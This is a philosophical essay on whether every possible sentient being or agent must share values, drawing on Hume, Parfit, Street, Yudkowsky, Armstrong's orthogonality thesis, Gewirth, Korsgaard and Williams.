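David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". He argued that reasoning can show a belief to be false because beliefs represent the world, but that desires don't represent anything and so can't be false. Reason can still correct a desire that depends on a mistaken belief. If I want to drink what is in a bottle because I think it is gin, I should stop wanting it when I learn that it is petrol. But if I want something for its own sake and know all the facts, reasoning can't show that my desire is mistaken.

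Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, cites Hume's view that it is not contrary to reason to prefer even "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater", and imagines someone who does. Proximus cares less about a pain the further in the future it is, and often puts off a mild pain even though he will suffer a much worse one later as a result. He knows the facts, thinks clearly and has no regrets. One objection is that a pain is no less painful for being further in the future. Parfit considers this an excellent argument, but not one that an egoist can use against Proximus, because a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's.

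Most of us also care whether pain is in the past or the future. In another of Parfit's cases, a patient wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten hours, since the surgery would be over.

Hume's claim is about what reason permits, but the universal criterion covers every possible sentient being, including irrational ones. If Hume is wrong, a being that would let the world end to spare its finger is irrational. It is still a sentient being that does not much value the world's survival, and another might not value it at all. So the held claim, that every possible being has the value now, can fail whether or not Hume is right. His claim matters more to the reflective version, which says that every being would hold the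 value after ideal reflection. Refuting that version requires a being that keeps its strange preferences after learning every relevant fact and removing every inconsistency.

### The mind with a trapdoor

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues that for any argument, however convincing we find it, some possible mind would not accept it. If that is right, nobody could rely on argument to persuade every possible mind to accept a value.

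Yudkowsky argues against the intuition that every mind contains a ghost, a core of reasonableness that would overrule the rest of the mind once it heard a good enough argument. People who imagine machines this way expect a computer to look over its code, find it unreasonable and reject it. He replies that the code is the machine itself, not advice the machine can reject. Removing every assumption from a mind would leave something as incapable of thought as a rock, not a perfectly impartial philosopher.

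One of his arguments relies on counting the minds that could be described in a trillion bits or fewer, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion such descriptions, a number with about 300 billion digits. Each is a chance for the claim "all minds do X" to be false and for the claim "some mind does X" to be true.

This is a good warning against generalising from human beings to all minds, but it does not show that any particular generalisation is false. If each mind had an independent 99.9999% chance of accepting an argument, the chance that all of them would accept it would be practically zero. But the chances need not be independent, and some are exactly 100%. No mind in the set will ever find the largest prime number, because there isn't one. If knowing something includes believing it, no mind knows anything that it doesn't believe. People who think that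 all minds share a value usually think this follows from what a mind is, so they will say it belongs with these examples. Counting minds can't show whether they are right. Yudkowsky is fairly careful, and says only that the count "would seem to argue" for his conclusion.

The trapdoor argument is better. Any thought must take place in a physical system. Yudkowsky imagines a mind in which a certain transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind assents to a persuasive argument. No law of nature forbids a near-copy of this mind in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under that transistor at the crucial moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The argument could convince the copy only if something stopped the grey man, and the copy contains nothing that would. Yudkowsky concludes that an argument is compelling only to minds that process it in a certain way.

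The copy is physically possible, so if it really rejects the argument, it refutes any claim that all logically possible minds would accept it. The copy could also be sentient. If we put the trapdoor in a human brain, so that a few neurons fire differently at one moment, the person would presumably stay conscious.

But the copy may not reject the argument. If only the transistor changes, and the mind still plans, speaks and acts as though the argument were sound, then the transistor no longer indicates whether the mind assents. A real dissenter would need changes in everything that normally follows from assent. Even then, if it granted every premise, saw that the conclusion followed and still refused to accept it, we might say that the grey man had interrupted its reasoning, as a stroke might. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, who think that some moral arguments hold for every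 rational being, usually mean that every rational being is committed to the conclusion, whether or not it admits this. A mind with a trapdoor is not a counterexample to their view, because they do not usually claim that everyone who heard the arguments would be persuaded.

A defender of shared values can restrict the domain to minds that reason properly, but must then define proper reasoning without mentioning the value in question. This is easy when the conclusion follows from premises the dissenter already accepts, because a dissenter who sees this and still denies the conclusion is inconsistent. It is harder when the conclusion is about what to value. An argument that we should care about strangers' pain presumably needs a premise about what matters, and a being that never accepted that premise can follow every step without error and still reject the conclusion.

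### Ideally coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street uses the term *ideally coherent eccentrics* for beings whose values strike most of us as bizarre or monstrous, but who are consistent and make no factual mistakes. They matter to Street because of her constructivist theory of reasons. As Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, the theory holds that something is a reason for an agent if and only if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons.

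Selim Berker's seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) explains what this scrutiny involves. If I judge that I have conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way, then by my own standards I have a reason to get on a plane. I can use this scrutiny to work out how to get to Rome, but not whether Rome is worth visiting. Judgements can also conflict. Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat the chilli in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long life, but the chilli contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. Street gives priority to whichever judgement is more deeply Beth's, which depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her other judgements. Berker objects that this solution is a substantive claim about reasons and does not follow merely from what it is to value something.

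The best-known eccentric is the ideally coherent Caligula, whom Street takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He understands exactly what his victims feel, and he plans well. The historical emperor may have had some buried sympathy, or a wish to be admired, that his cruelty frustrated. Gibbard's Caligula has neither, nor any other deeper value that could override the torture as Beth's wish to live overrides the chilli. On Street's account, he has conclusive reason to torture people.

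John Danaher's commentary on a paper by Street, *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), sorts philosophers by their response to this case. Kantians deny that such an agent could exist because they think certain moral values are part of being an agent. Humeans, including Street, think he could exist and could have reason to torture. Moral realists, who believe in moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes, agree that he could exist but say he would be wrong to act on his values. The disagreement between Humeans and realists makes no difference to the universal criterion. If Caligula is possible, a possible sentient being lacks the value of less suffering for anyone, whatever reasons he has. Of the three views, only the Kantian one could exclude him, and the next section examines the argument for it.

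Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes another eccentric, a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony on a Tuesday than a much milder pain on a Wednesday. Parfit considers him plainly irrational, since his only reason for disregarding a pain is that it will come on a Tuesday, whereas Proximus can at least say that a pain matters less to him because it is distant.

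Street responds by asking what such a man would be like in detail. Richard Chappell describes her answer in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). One possibility is that the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he wakes up horrified and tries to cancel it. His Monday and Tuesday selves effectively work against each other, almost as though a different agent took over his body once a week.

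The other possibility is that he remains indifferent during Tuesday itself. Street calls this man Indy, and supposes that some bizarre course of evolution gave his species a regular psychological cycle, one part of which happens to fall on Tuesdays. During that part, Indy feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals. Knowing this, he sees no point in avoiding pain on Tuesdays, either beforehand or afterwards. Described this way, he seems less irrational.

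Street also mentions a hand-clasper and a grass-counter, each of whom cares about that activity above all else. The grass-counter comes from John Rawls, who imagined an intelligent man who solves difficult mathematical problems for a fee but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on well-trimmed lawns. We could fill in their psychology in the same way. Perhaps the grass-counter belongs to a species that once depended on knowing exactly how much grass a field held, and finishing a count satisfies him as finishing a piece of music satisfies us. The hand-clasper might feel about clasping his hands as some of us do about prayer. It is hard to find an inconsistency in either description.

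Many people resist Caligula more because they find it repugnant that he could have reason to torture than because they find him incoherent. Danaher lists four replies from Street. The conditions for perfect coherence are so strict that actual people are unlikely to meet them. If we could picture such a being fully and vividly, the claim about his reasons would probably seem less odd. His reasons are not ours, so we can still condemn him, and we would be entitled to stop him. According to a comment on a blog post by exapologist (2013), *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, Street also suggests separating moral reasons from reasons overall, so that Caligula could have most reason to do something morally monstrous. These replies may make Street's theory easier to accept, but finding Caligula's reasons repugnant is not evidence that he is impossible.

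Street concludes that human beings have similar reasons only because we happen to have similar starting points and circumstances, including our human nature. If we had evolved very differently, other things would have mattered to us, and we would not have been mistaken.

### Chappell's replies

Chappell thinks that Street has made Indy reasonable by changing the example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon and couldn't tell what day it was, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. This suggests that his preferences depend on how the pain feels, not on what day it is. Many of us would schedule a painful procedure for a day when it would not make us suffer.

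Chappell thinks a fair test requires a man whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such. Pain must also feel the same on any day, so Chappell offers the man a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. The Tuesday session gives him intense suffering, and the machine may first convince him that it is Wednesday so that he does not detach himself. The Wednesday session gives him only moderate suffering. A man who was truly indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays would choose the Tuesday session. If Indy chooses the Wednesday session, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the Tuesday session, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's original man.

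This seems right about Indy. But if we make an eccentric's strange values intelligible by connecting them to a value we already share, the eccentric is no longer a counterexample. Indy may dislike suffering as much as we do. Caligula is different, because however we explain his delight in other people's pain, he still does not want less of it.

Chappell finds the man who chooses the intense suffering intuitively irrational, but this does not show that he is impossible, since he need not contradict himself or misunderstand what the machine will do. Unless a closer look at suffering rules him out, he remains a counterexample to the claim that every possible being cares about all of its own future suffering. He is consistent with the weaker claim that every possible being cares about some of it, because he cares as much as anyone about suffering on the other six days.

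Chappell has also answered an argument of Street's about the number of possible coherent eccentrics. Street argues that if moral realism is true, some coherent set of values is correct and countless others are mistaken, and evolution might have given us any of them. She compares a realist who is confident that our values are correct to someone who insists she has won the New York lottery when she knows only that she bought a ticket. Street thinks the realist should conclude that her own values are probably as mistaken as those of Caligula and the grass-counter.

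Chappell replies that this comparison works only if each coherent set of values is about equally likely to be correct. We give lottery tickets equal odds because we know how the draw works, but no such process decided whether pain is bad. Chappell thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad in itself than that it is good. If Street says that realists ought to spread their confidence evenly, and that this is true independently of anyone's attitudes, she assumes the kind of truth she was arguing against. Chappell accepts that we are lucky to have a psychology that gets such things right, but does not think this luck is a reason to distrust that psychology.

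A coherent lover of pain could make the same speech with the odds reversed. Chappell would say that the form of the speech is fine but the speaker is mistaken about pain. This may be a good defence of realism, but Chappell would be conceding that such a being can be coherent. The defence also gives no reason to expect that the lover of pain, or Caligula, would change his values on reflection.

### Would greater intelligence make a difference?

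In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues against the expectation that any sufficiently intelligent being would see what is worth wanting. He defends a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, according to which more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Armstrong also notes that the intelligence of famous scientists is a poor guide to their ethics, which ranged from Darwin's humanitarianism to Newton's vindictiveness.

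Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long. An agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is, or five planets' worth of material to store a description of it, cannot function as an intelligent being. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other final goal.

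The argument begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that seeks as much reward as possible. If we can measure progress towards a goal, we can reward AIXI for that progress, and it will pursue the goal as effectively as any other. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent with similar powers that must design a machine that could exist in our world and pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must claim that, for some goal, even this designer would fail, a highly motivated human society would fail given a million years and huge resources, and no evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient creature with that goal. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. He also points to the range of goals humans already have, from those of saints and firefighters to those of serial killers and people who eat parts of themselves.

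Armstrong defines "intelligence" as the ability to achieve goals effectively in varied situations, so it is not very surprising that intelligence doesn't determine what the goals are. He admits that some philosophers will find the thesis too obvious to need defending. A critic who thinks that real understanding includes seeing what is worth pursuing could accept the whole argument and say that it concerns only efficiency. Defining "intelligent" so that the question of kindness can't arise is as unfair as defining "rational" so that every rational being is kind. But the critic still has to explain what Caligula has failed to understand, given that he knows exactly what his victims feel.

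A more serious limitation for our purposes is that the thesis is about agents, and an efficient agent need not feel anything. To get from "an agent could have this goal" to "a sentient being could have it", we also have to assume that we could make the agent conscious without changing what it wants. This is plausible for an agent whose goal is to count blades of grass, but much less clear for one that seeks its own agony as a final goal, because wanting a feeling to stop may be part of what makes it agonising.

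### The same argument applied to logic

If Yudkowsky's argument shows that no moral argument would persuade every possible mind, it shows the same about every proof in arithmetic, because a mind could just as easily be built to reject 2 + 2 = 4 or the simplest rule of logic. Some possible mind would therefore not accept arithmetic, but this does not make arithmetic a matter of opinion, just as small children's mistakes in addition do not. Yudkowsky's argument therefore can't be refuted on the grounds that it abolishes arithmetic.

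Yudkowsky draws a similar lesson from an example about probability. Two reasoners draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, and each estimates the probability that the next ball is red. One uses Laplace's standard rule, which adds one to the number of red balls drawn and two to the total drawn, and gets (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7. The other says 2/7. Yudkowsky does not say what the second reasoner believed beforehand, but she would get 2/7 if she was certain that the barrel started with six red balls and six white ones and that drawn balls are not put back. Two of the seven remaining balls would then be red. Both reasoners have applied the rules of probability correctly, and they disagree because they began with different beliefs about the barrel.

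Yudkowsky disagrees with philosophers who conclude that such reasoning is arbitrary because it can't force everyone to agree. He says that persuading every physically possible mind cannot be what makes an inference valid or a belief justified, because no inference meets that standard. This seems correct, and it limits what the trapdoor argument can show about values. A mind that rejects kindness counts against the claim that every being values kindness, but its existence does not prove that it has no obligation to be kind, any more than a mind that rejects arithmetic proves that 2 + 2 could be 5. Moral realists rely on this point, which a later section covers.

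There may still be limits on how much logic a mind can reject. A mind that never drew any conclusion from anything would hardly count as having beliefs. Street relies on a similar limit. According to Guardo, she thinks nothing about reasons holds from every standpoint, except that every agent has conclusive reason to accept constructivism itself. She supports this exception by arguing that evolution shaped our values and that realists can't explain why it would have led us to the truth about them.

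Guardo replies with an imaginary believer called Shannon. Shannon usually accepts whatever her other beliefs make very likely, unless accepting it would make her severely depressed. Concluding that most of her values have nothing to do with the truth would make her that depressed. Or she might not compare scientific hypotheses by simplicity and explanatory power, as Street's argument requires. Shannon is peculiar, but it would be hard to deny that she has beliefs. Guardo argues that if Street is right that reasons for belief also depend on a person's standpoint, then Shannon need not have conclusive reason to accept constructivism, and even Street's one exception fails. Her case also suggests that a believer must follow some rules of reasoning, although there may be no particular rule that every believer must follow.

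Logic differs from values in that a mistake in logic can make a mind fail by its own standards. A grass-counter who thinks that 2 + 2 = 5 will miscount his lawns, so he has a reason to learn arithmetic whatever else he cares about. Caligula's cruelty does not get in the way of anything he wants, so he has no such reason to give it up.

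## Must every agent value its own freedom?

Kantians think Caligula does have such a reason. They think his cruelty conflicts with something he has to accept in order to act at all, much as the grass-counter's bad arithmetic conflicts with his counting. According to *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden 2018), the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks moral duties follow from using practical reason, whatever one uses it for, while Street thinks practical reason as such commits us to hardly anything.

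Korsgaard and Alan Gewirth, another American philosopher, argue that every agent must value its own freedom or power of choice, and must therefore value everyone else's. The second claim is much harder to establish than the first.

### Kant on rational beings as such

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant insists that moral laws hold for every rational being, not only for humans. He thinks the command not to lie would not be a moral law if it applied only to us. In his view, moral laws bind with absolute necessity, which experience can't provide. We learn from experience what people are like, but people could have been different, so a rule that depends on human needs or feelings, which Kant calls a practical rule, might not apply to other rational beings. He concludes that moral laws must come from the concept of a rational being in general, and that we need facts about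 human nature only to apply them, as we need facts about the world to apply pure mathematics.

This argument shows only that if there are moral laws that bind absolutely, they don't rest on human nature. Someone who agrees with Hume that morality does rest on human nature can accept this and conclude that there are no such laws. Even after stating his supreme principle of morality, Kant says he has not yet proved that it is binding.

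Kant's phrase "every rational being" includes God, if there is one. Kant says that the moral law also holds for a perfectly good will, but that "ought" is out of place there because such a will already wants what the law requires. "Every rational being" excludes the rock-dweller and probably most animals. Kant classes beings without reason as things, which have only relative worth as means.

Kant thought that all rational beings must wish to be entirely free of inclinations, the desires that come from our needs and feelings, but the grass-counter has no such wish. Kant himself later wrote that natural inclinations are good and that trying to root them out would be futile and even blameworthy.

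### What the universal-law test excludes

Kant's supreme principle is to act only on maxims that we could at the same time will as universal laws. A maxim is the rule a person acts on, such as "when I need money, I will promise to repay it although I know I can't". To test a maxim, we imagine that everyone acts on it as if by a law of nature, then ask whether such a world is conceivable and whether we could will it.

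The false promise fails because we cannot conceive of a world in which everyone in need of money makes one. Nobody would believe the promise, so it would no longer get anyone a loan. In another of Kant's examples, someone who is comfortably off refuses to help others. Kant thinks that a world in which everyone refused is conceivable, and might even be better than one in which everybody chatters about sympathy and cheats when they can. But he thinks nobody could will it, because anyone might one day need help.

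So the test excludes policies that work only if other people don't follow them, and some that would deprive the agent of something it may need. Allen Wood, who translated this edition, notes that the test yields hardly any positive duties. It can rule out a particular maxim of false promising without establishing a general duty to keep promises. When Kant later drew up a full list of ethical duties, he based only the duty to help others on universal laws and derived the other fifteen from the value of humanity.

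Even the duty to help others depends on what the agent needs. A being that nothing could harm, and that lacked nothing, could will a world in which nobody helped anyone. So could a being that sometimes needed help but would rather do without it than give any. Kant criticises the Golden Rule, which tells us to treat others as we want them to treat us, because many people would gladly give up help from others if it excused them from helping. Such people seem to be just as much of a problem for his own test. Caligula might also pass it, if he loves suffering so much that he would accept his own suffering in exchange for a world full of torturers.

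Critics since Hegel have called Kant's principle empty. Korsgaard thinks they are partly right. In *The Sources of Normativity*, lectures she gave in 1992 (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 2024), she separates two principles that Kant did not distinguish. The first, which she calls the categorical imperative, requires us to act only on maxims we could will as laws. The second, which she calls the moral law, is stricter and allows only maxims that every rational being could accept as shared rules for a workable system of cooperation.

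Korsgaard thinks Kant showed that any free will is bound by the categorical imperative. A free will needs some principle to choose by, nothing outside it can impose one, and the categorical imperative requires only that it choose a law. But laws differ in how much they cover. A person who always treats the desire of the moment as a reason follows what Korsgaard calls the law of a wanton. An egoist follows a law that covers the interests of one whole life. Only a law that covers every rational being is the moral law, and Kant's argument about free will does not show that we must choose it. Wantons, egoists and people who follow the moral law can all obey the categorical imperative, so its content is formal.

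### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) starts from the fact that someone is acting for a purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* and a course handout, Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021), both outline the reasoning. Each agent is supposed to go through it in the first person:

1. I act for some end, E. (This is true of any agent by definition, though E can be anything.)
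2. I regard E as good. (Any agent must do so, but "good" means only good by whatever standard led it to pursue E. Caligula regards torture as good in this sense.)
3. I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods. (Any agent must, because it needs them to pursue E or any other end.)
4. I must claim rights to freedom and well-being, which means holding that others ought at least not to interfere with them. (Any agent must, on pain of contradiction.)
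5. I must claim these rights because I am an agent. (Any agent must, since no narrower reason will do.)
6. So I must grant the same rights to every agent. (Any agent must, to be consistent.)

Gewirth calls the result the *Principle of Generic Consistency*, which says that every agent should act in accord with the rights to freedom and well-being of those its actions affect, as well as its own. "Generic" refers to the features that all action shares. Gewirth intends every step of the argument to hold for any possible agent. Toddington quotes a summary in which Gewirth describes the argument in three stages, each about "every agent".

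Gewirth concludes only that an agent who denies that agents have rights contradicts the fact that he or she is an agent, not that agents have rights outright. He calls conclusions of this kind *dialectically necessary*. Beyleveld, in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, describes them as strict requirements of an agent's understanding of itself, and defends the method against critics who ask why anyone should care about being an agent. If the argument works, Caligula is committed to respecting other people's freedom even if he does not care about it. The argument would then support a version of the binding claim limited to agents, but the held claim would still be false.

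The argument then moves from claiming rights to granting them to others. Suppose Caligula says that he has a right to freedom because he is emperor. He must then accept that he would lose the right if he lost the throne. But he would still be an agent who needs his freedom, so by step 4 he would still have to claim a right to it. Being emperor therefore can't be the reason he has the right, and neither can being Roman, clever or strong. If being an agent is enough to give him the right, every other agent has it too. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth says that the rights are only prudential until this point, and become moral once the agent has to admit that all other prospective agents have them too.

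The argument for claiming rights in the first place is less convincing. Suppose I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone. Then I accept that they may interfere, and so that I may end up without freedom and well-being. But I have already accepted that I must have them. I can't accept both, so I have to say that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone.

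An agent can accept both "I must keep this" and "you may try to take it" without contradiction, because the first is about what she needs and the second is about what someone else is permitted to do. For example, a chess player who wants to win must keep her king safe, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to stop attacking it.

A defender of Gewirth could reply that chess players have agreed to a contest, and that they would still claim a right not to be poisoned during it. They probably would, but this shows only that most of us claim rights to some of the things we need. Gewirth has to show that an agent would contradict itself by not claiming such rights.

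### Williams's objection

Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), grants that agents want to succeed in what they do, and that they therefore want freedom and will oppose anyone who tries to take it away. He denies that this commits them to claiming a right to freedom, or to caring about anyone else's. I can oppose you by hiding, bargaining or fighting back without thinking that you are breaking a rule. If I were making rules for all agents, I would want one that protected my freedom, but wanting to be free doesn't give me that job.

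Williams also thinks that practical reasoning is first-personal, unlike reasoning about facts. If I am working out whether a bridge will hold, my answer should be right for anybody with the same evidence. If I am working out whether to cross it, I am asking what *I* should do, and someone who has no wish to get to the other side can reach a different answer without either of us being mistaken. My desires are still mine even when I step back and reflect on them.

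We can use the notation from earlier to show what is missing. Let Ax mean "x is an agent" and let f(x) be the freedom of x. The claim that Williams is willing to grant, at least if wanting counts as valuing, is

□∀x(Ax → Vxf(x))

which says that, necessarily, every agent values its own freedom. This is a self-directed value, like the comfort of the two beings on the raft. Morality needs something more like

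□∀x∀y((Ax ∧ Ay) → Oxf(y))

which says that, necessarily, every agent ought to value the freedom of every agent. Consistency does not take us from one to the other. If I think my need for freedom gives me a reason to protect my freedom, I have to admit that your need gives you a reason to protect yours. I can admit this and still take the blanket.

The word "right" makes this gap easy to miss. If Caligula bases his claim to a right only on his own needs, consistency requires him to admit that his victims have the same kind of basis for claims against him, but he can admit this and still ignore their claims. If he means that other people have a reason to respect his freedom whatever they want, consistency does require him to respect theirs, but his own needs are not enough to support that claim.

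In *Williams' False Dilemma*, Beyleveld (2013) objects that Williams never presents Gewirth's actual argument. Beyleveld also thinks Williams offers a false choice between the reasons of real people, which depend on their particular interests and so are not impartial, and the reasons of an abstract rational agent, which are not reasons for anybody real. Beyleveld argues that being an agent and being a particular agent are inseparable, so a reason that someone has as an agent is also a reason for that particular person. He adds that Gewirth's principle still allows people to live lives that respect their personal interests.

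Beyleveld's reply to the complaint that Gewirth is addressing an imaginary person is fair. Albert needs freedom because he is an agent, and the need is his own. But it doesn't follow that his need gives Betty a reason to leave him alone, or vice versa. To show that, Beyleveld relies on Gewirth's claim that an agent contradicts itself if it claims no rights. Williams could reject that claim and still accept everything Beyleveld says about Albert.

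In *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024), Bauhn asks why a prudent agent should claim rights to what agents in general need, and not just to what it needs for its own projects, a question critics have mostly neglected. He argues that prudence, as Gewirth understands it, makes agents identify with the role of an agent in general, which gives them reason to accept that all agents have the same rights. It makes sense for people whose plans may change to protect their ability to act on later plans. But a tenant can know that she needs what every tenant needs and still outbid the others for the last flat. Some possible agents also aren't prudent, such as Proximus, who cares less about his future the further away it is. An agent with a single short project has no later plans to protect.

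### From valuing anything to valuing humanity

Kant also stated his principle as a rule to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, never merely as a means but always at the same time as an end. By "humanity" he means rational nature, so the rule covers other rational beings. He argues that each of us necessarily regards our own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does the same on the same rational ground. He concludes that rational nature is an end for everyone.

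This argument has the same gap as Gewirth's, because "each of us is an end to ourselves" does not imply that each of us is an end to everyone. Kant adds in a footnote that he is only postulating the claim about other rational beings and will give the grounds for it in the book's last section.

In her lectures, Korsgaard tries to show in more detail why we must value our own humanity. She begins with our ability to reflect. Animals, as she describes them, simply act on their desires, but we can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. To answer, we need a conception of ourselves that matters to us, which she calls a *practical identity*. A psychiatrist, for example, keeps her patients' secrets because being a psychiatrist matters to her. Other people act as parents, friends or members of a religion.

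We could give up many of these identities, but a reflective being that gave up all of them would have no reason to do anything. We need a practical identity because we are reflective animals, not because we are psychiatrists or parents, and being a reflective animal is what Korsgaard means by our humanity. So if I treat anything as a reason, I am relying on my humanity to make it one, and Korsgaard concludes that I have to value my humanity. Her conclusion assumes that there are reasons for action.

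Many readers have asked why the source of all our values must itself be valuable. A man who loves brass bands only because of a blow to the head need not value the blow. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) says she no longer needs the principle that whatever makes value possible is valuable. She now thinks that valuing people just means treating what they choose, or what is in their interests, as worth pursuing. If you pursue your own ends only because they are yours, you already value yourself in this sense.

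This is an improvement, but some agents may not fit. The grass-counter might believe that grass deserves to be counted, and would deserve it just as much if he had never been born. He would then have a reason to count besides wanting to. Korsgaard may be right to reject the view that things like grass have value independently of anyone who values them, but an agent can act on that view even if it is mistaken.

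### From my humanity to yours

Korsgaard agrees with Williams that consistency is not enough to make me value your humanity. It only requires me to accept that your desires are reasons for you. In her lectures she argues that reasons can't be private, and tries to show from this that I must value your humanity too.

Christine Korsgaard starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. If I name a sensation "S", and only my own inclination to say "S" settles whether I am using the word correctly, then I can never be wrong, so the word has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons. To call something a reason is to say that someone should act on it, so one party must lay down the requirement and another must be able to fail to meet it. When I reason alone, I play both parts. But if I can bind myself in this way, she thinks I must also be able to bind you.

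She thinks this happens all the time. If I call your name, you can keep walking, but you will probably feel that you should explain why. If a student asks to see you and you arrange to meet tomorrow at three, the two of you have reached a decision by reasoning together. And if you are tormenting me and I ask how you would like it if someone did that to you, you realise that you would resent it as well as dislike it. To resent it is to think that your tormentor has a reason to stop. You would think so just because you are someone, and I am someone too, so you have to admit that you have a reason to stop.

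This is a persuasive description of how people treat each other, but it has several problems as an argument about all possible agents. The comparison with language shows at most that other people must be able to understand my reasons. Korsgaard herself says that Wittgenstein's argument rules out only languages that nobody else could learn. Caligula could explain his reasons clearly, and his listeners would understand them without having any reason to help him.

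The question about torment also works only on someone who would feel resentment. Caligula might hate being tortured without thinking that his torturer had any reason to stop. He also already knows that his victims are people, since he enjoys their suffering. Korsgaard says that in practice the argument never fails in this way, and that human beings are social animals "in a deep way". But a conscious hunter that had always lived alone and had no language could be an agent without being social at all.

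In a later paper, Korsgaard takes a different approach to the person who values only his own humanity, comparing humanity to citizenship. If being a citizen gives me the right to vote, I can't deny that it gives you the same right, because citizenship is a status that carries certain powers. By contrast, I could perhaps treasure my own intelligence and care nothing for yours. She thinks that when we treat our ends as good, we claim a status more like citizenship. We act as legislators, and we have to recognise everyone else with that status as a fellow legislator.

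But fellow citizens already belong to one country with one set of laws. Suppose instead that each agent is like the king of a separate country. Each king has authority because he is a king, and each admits that the others are kings too. It doesn't follow that a king must obey the other kings' laws or let them vote on his. The citizenship comparison works only if all agents belong to a single moral community, which is what Korsgaard was trying to show.

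Constitutivism is the view that some norms follow from what it is to be an agent. Luca Ferrero's entry on it in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes a more general difficulty. If being an agent means only being able to act for reasons, it is hard to derive particular moral rules from agency. If it means something more demanding, such as accepting only reasons that every rational agent could accept, the rules follow more easily, but then we need an argument that all agents must be like that. Korsgaard's later work on agency takes the more demanding view.

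Korsgaard thinks every reflective being faces certain problems, such as what to aim for and what to do, but she does not expect all such beings to agree on particular values. She regards our most general concepts, such as "good" and "right", as names for these problems. She imagines scientists on Jupiter who hear colours instead of seeing them. Since they ask what they ought to believe, she thinks they would share these concepts, though their answers to the problems might be quite different from ours.

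### An agent that wants to stop existing

Imagine a being whose only aim is to stop existing, though it isn't in pain or despair. It is walking to a lake whose water will dissolve it.

This being acts for an end and regards the end as good, so Gewirth's argument applies to it. It needs enough freedom and well-being to reach the lake, and it would object if someone locked it up on the way. But it values both only as means, and only until it arrives, and it may not even need them. If all it wants is to be gone, it would be just as happy for a passing stranger to dissolve it without asking. That would end its freedom and well-being but give it everything it wanted. It has to object to the stranger only if it wants to end its existence by its own action.

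If Gewirth is right that agents must claim rights, the being would claim a right to walk to the lake in peace, and would have to respect the freedom of everyone it met. It would not have to claim a right to be kept alive. Beyleveld says that Gewirth's principle allows an agent to damage its own ability to act unless this does disproportionate damage, against their will, to other agents' ability to act. Kant's rule about humanity forbids such self-damage except to prevent an equal or greater harm.

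Kant's universal-law argument against suicide doesn't apply to the being in the desert. He imagines someone who wants to die out of self-love because life promises more trouble than pleasure, and argues that a system of nature would contradict itself if the feeling meant to preserve life also destroyed it. The being has no such feeling. Kant also argues from humanity that a person who kills himself to escape a burdensome condition uses himself merely as a means to a bearable one. This doesn't fit a being with no burden to escape, though Kant would still say that it may not dispose of a rational being, including itself.

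Korsgaard (2021) asks why, if our humanity gives us the standing to confer value on our ends, we could not confer value on our own death. She does not defend Kant's prohibition on suicide. On her account, a being that chooses to die still values itself in one sense, because it treats its own choice as a good enough reason to act. It doesn't follow that it must want to go on existing. Similarly, a parliament's vote to dissolve itself counts because the parliament has the authority to hold it.

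Even if every agent must value its freedom in some way, it need not value its survival or value freedom for its own sake. It may value only the freedom its present aim requires, and only for as long as the aim requires it.

### Who is left out

None of these arguments covers sentient beings that do not act. The rock-dweller has no ends to pursue, so it does not need freedom to pursue them, and it makes no choices that it could treat as a source of reasons. Unlike the colour-watcher, it may want something to stop (its ache), but that want does not require it to claim a right or adopt a practical identity.

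Both arguments probably also leave out some beings that do act. A fox hunting a rabbit acts for an end based on what it believes, which makes it an agent in the sense used here. But it is hard to believe that the fox claims rights, even implicitly, and Korsgaard says that animals do not ask whether their desires are reasons. Her argument covers reflective agents, and Gewirth's covers agents that can at least think about what others ought to do. If we reserve the word "agent" for such beings, both arguments will cover every agent, but they still won't apply to the fox.

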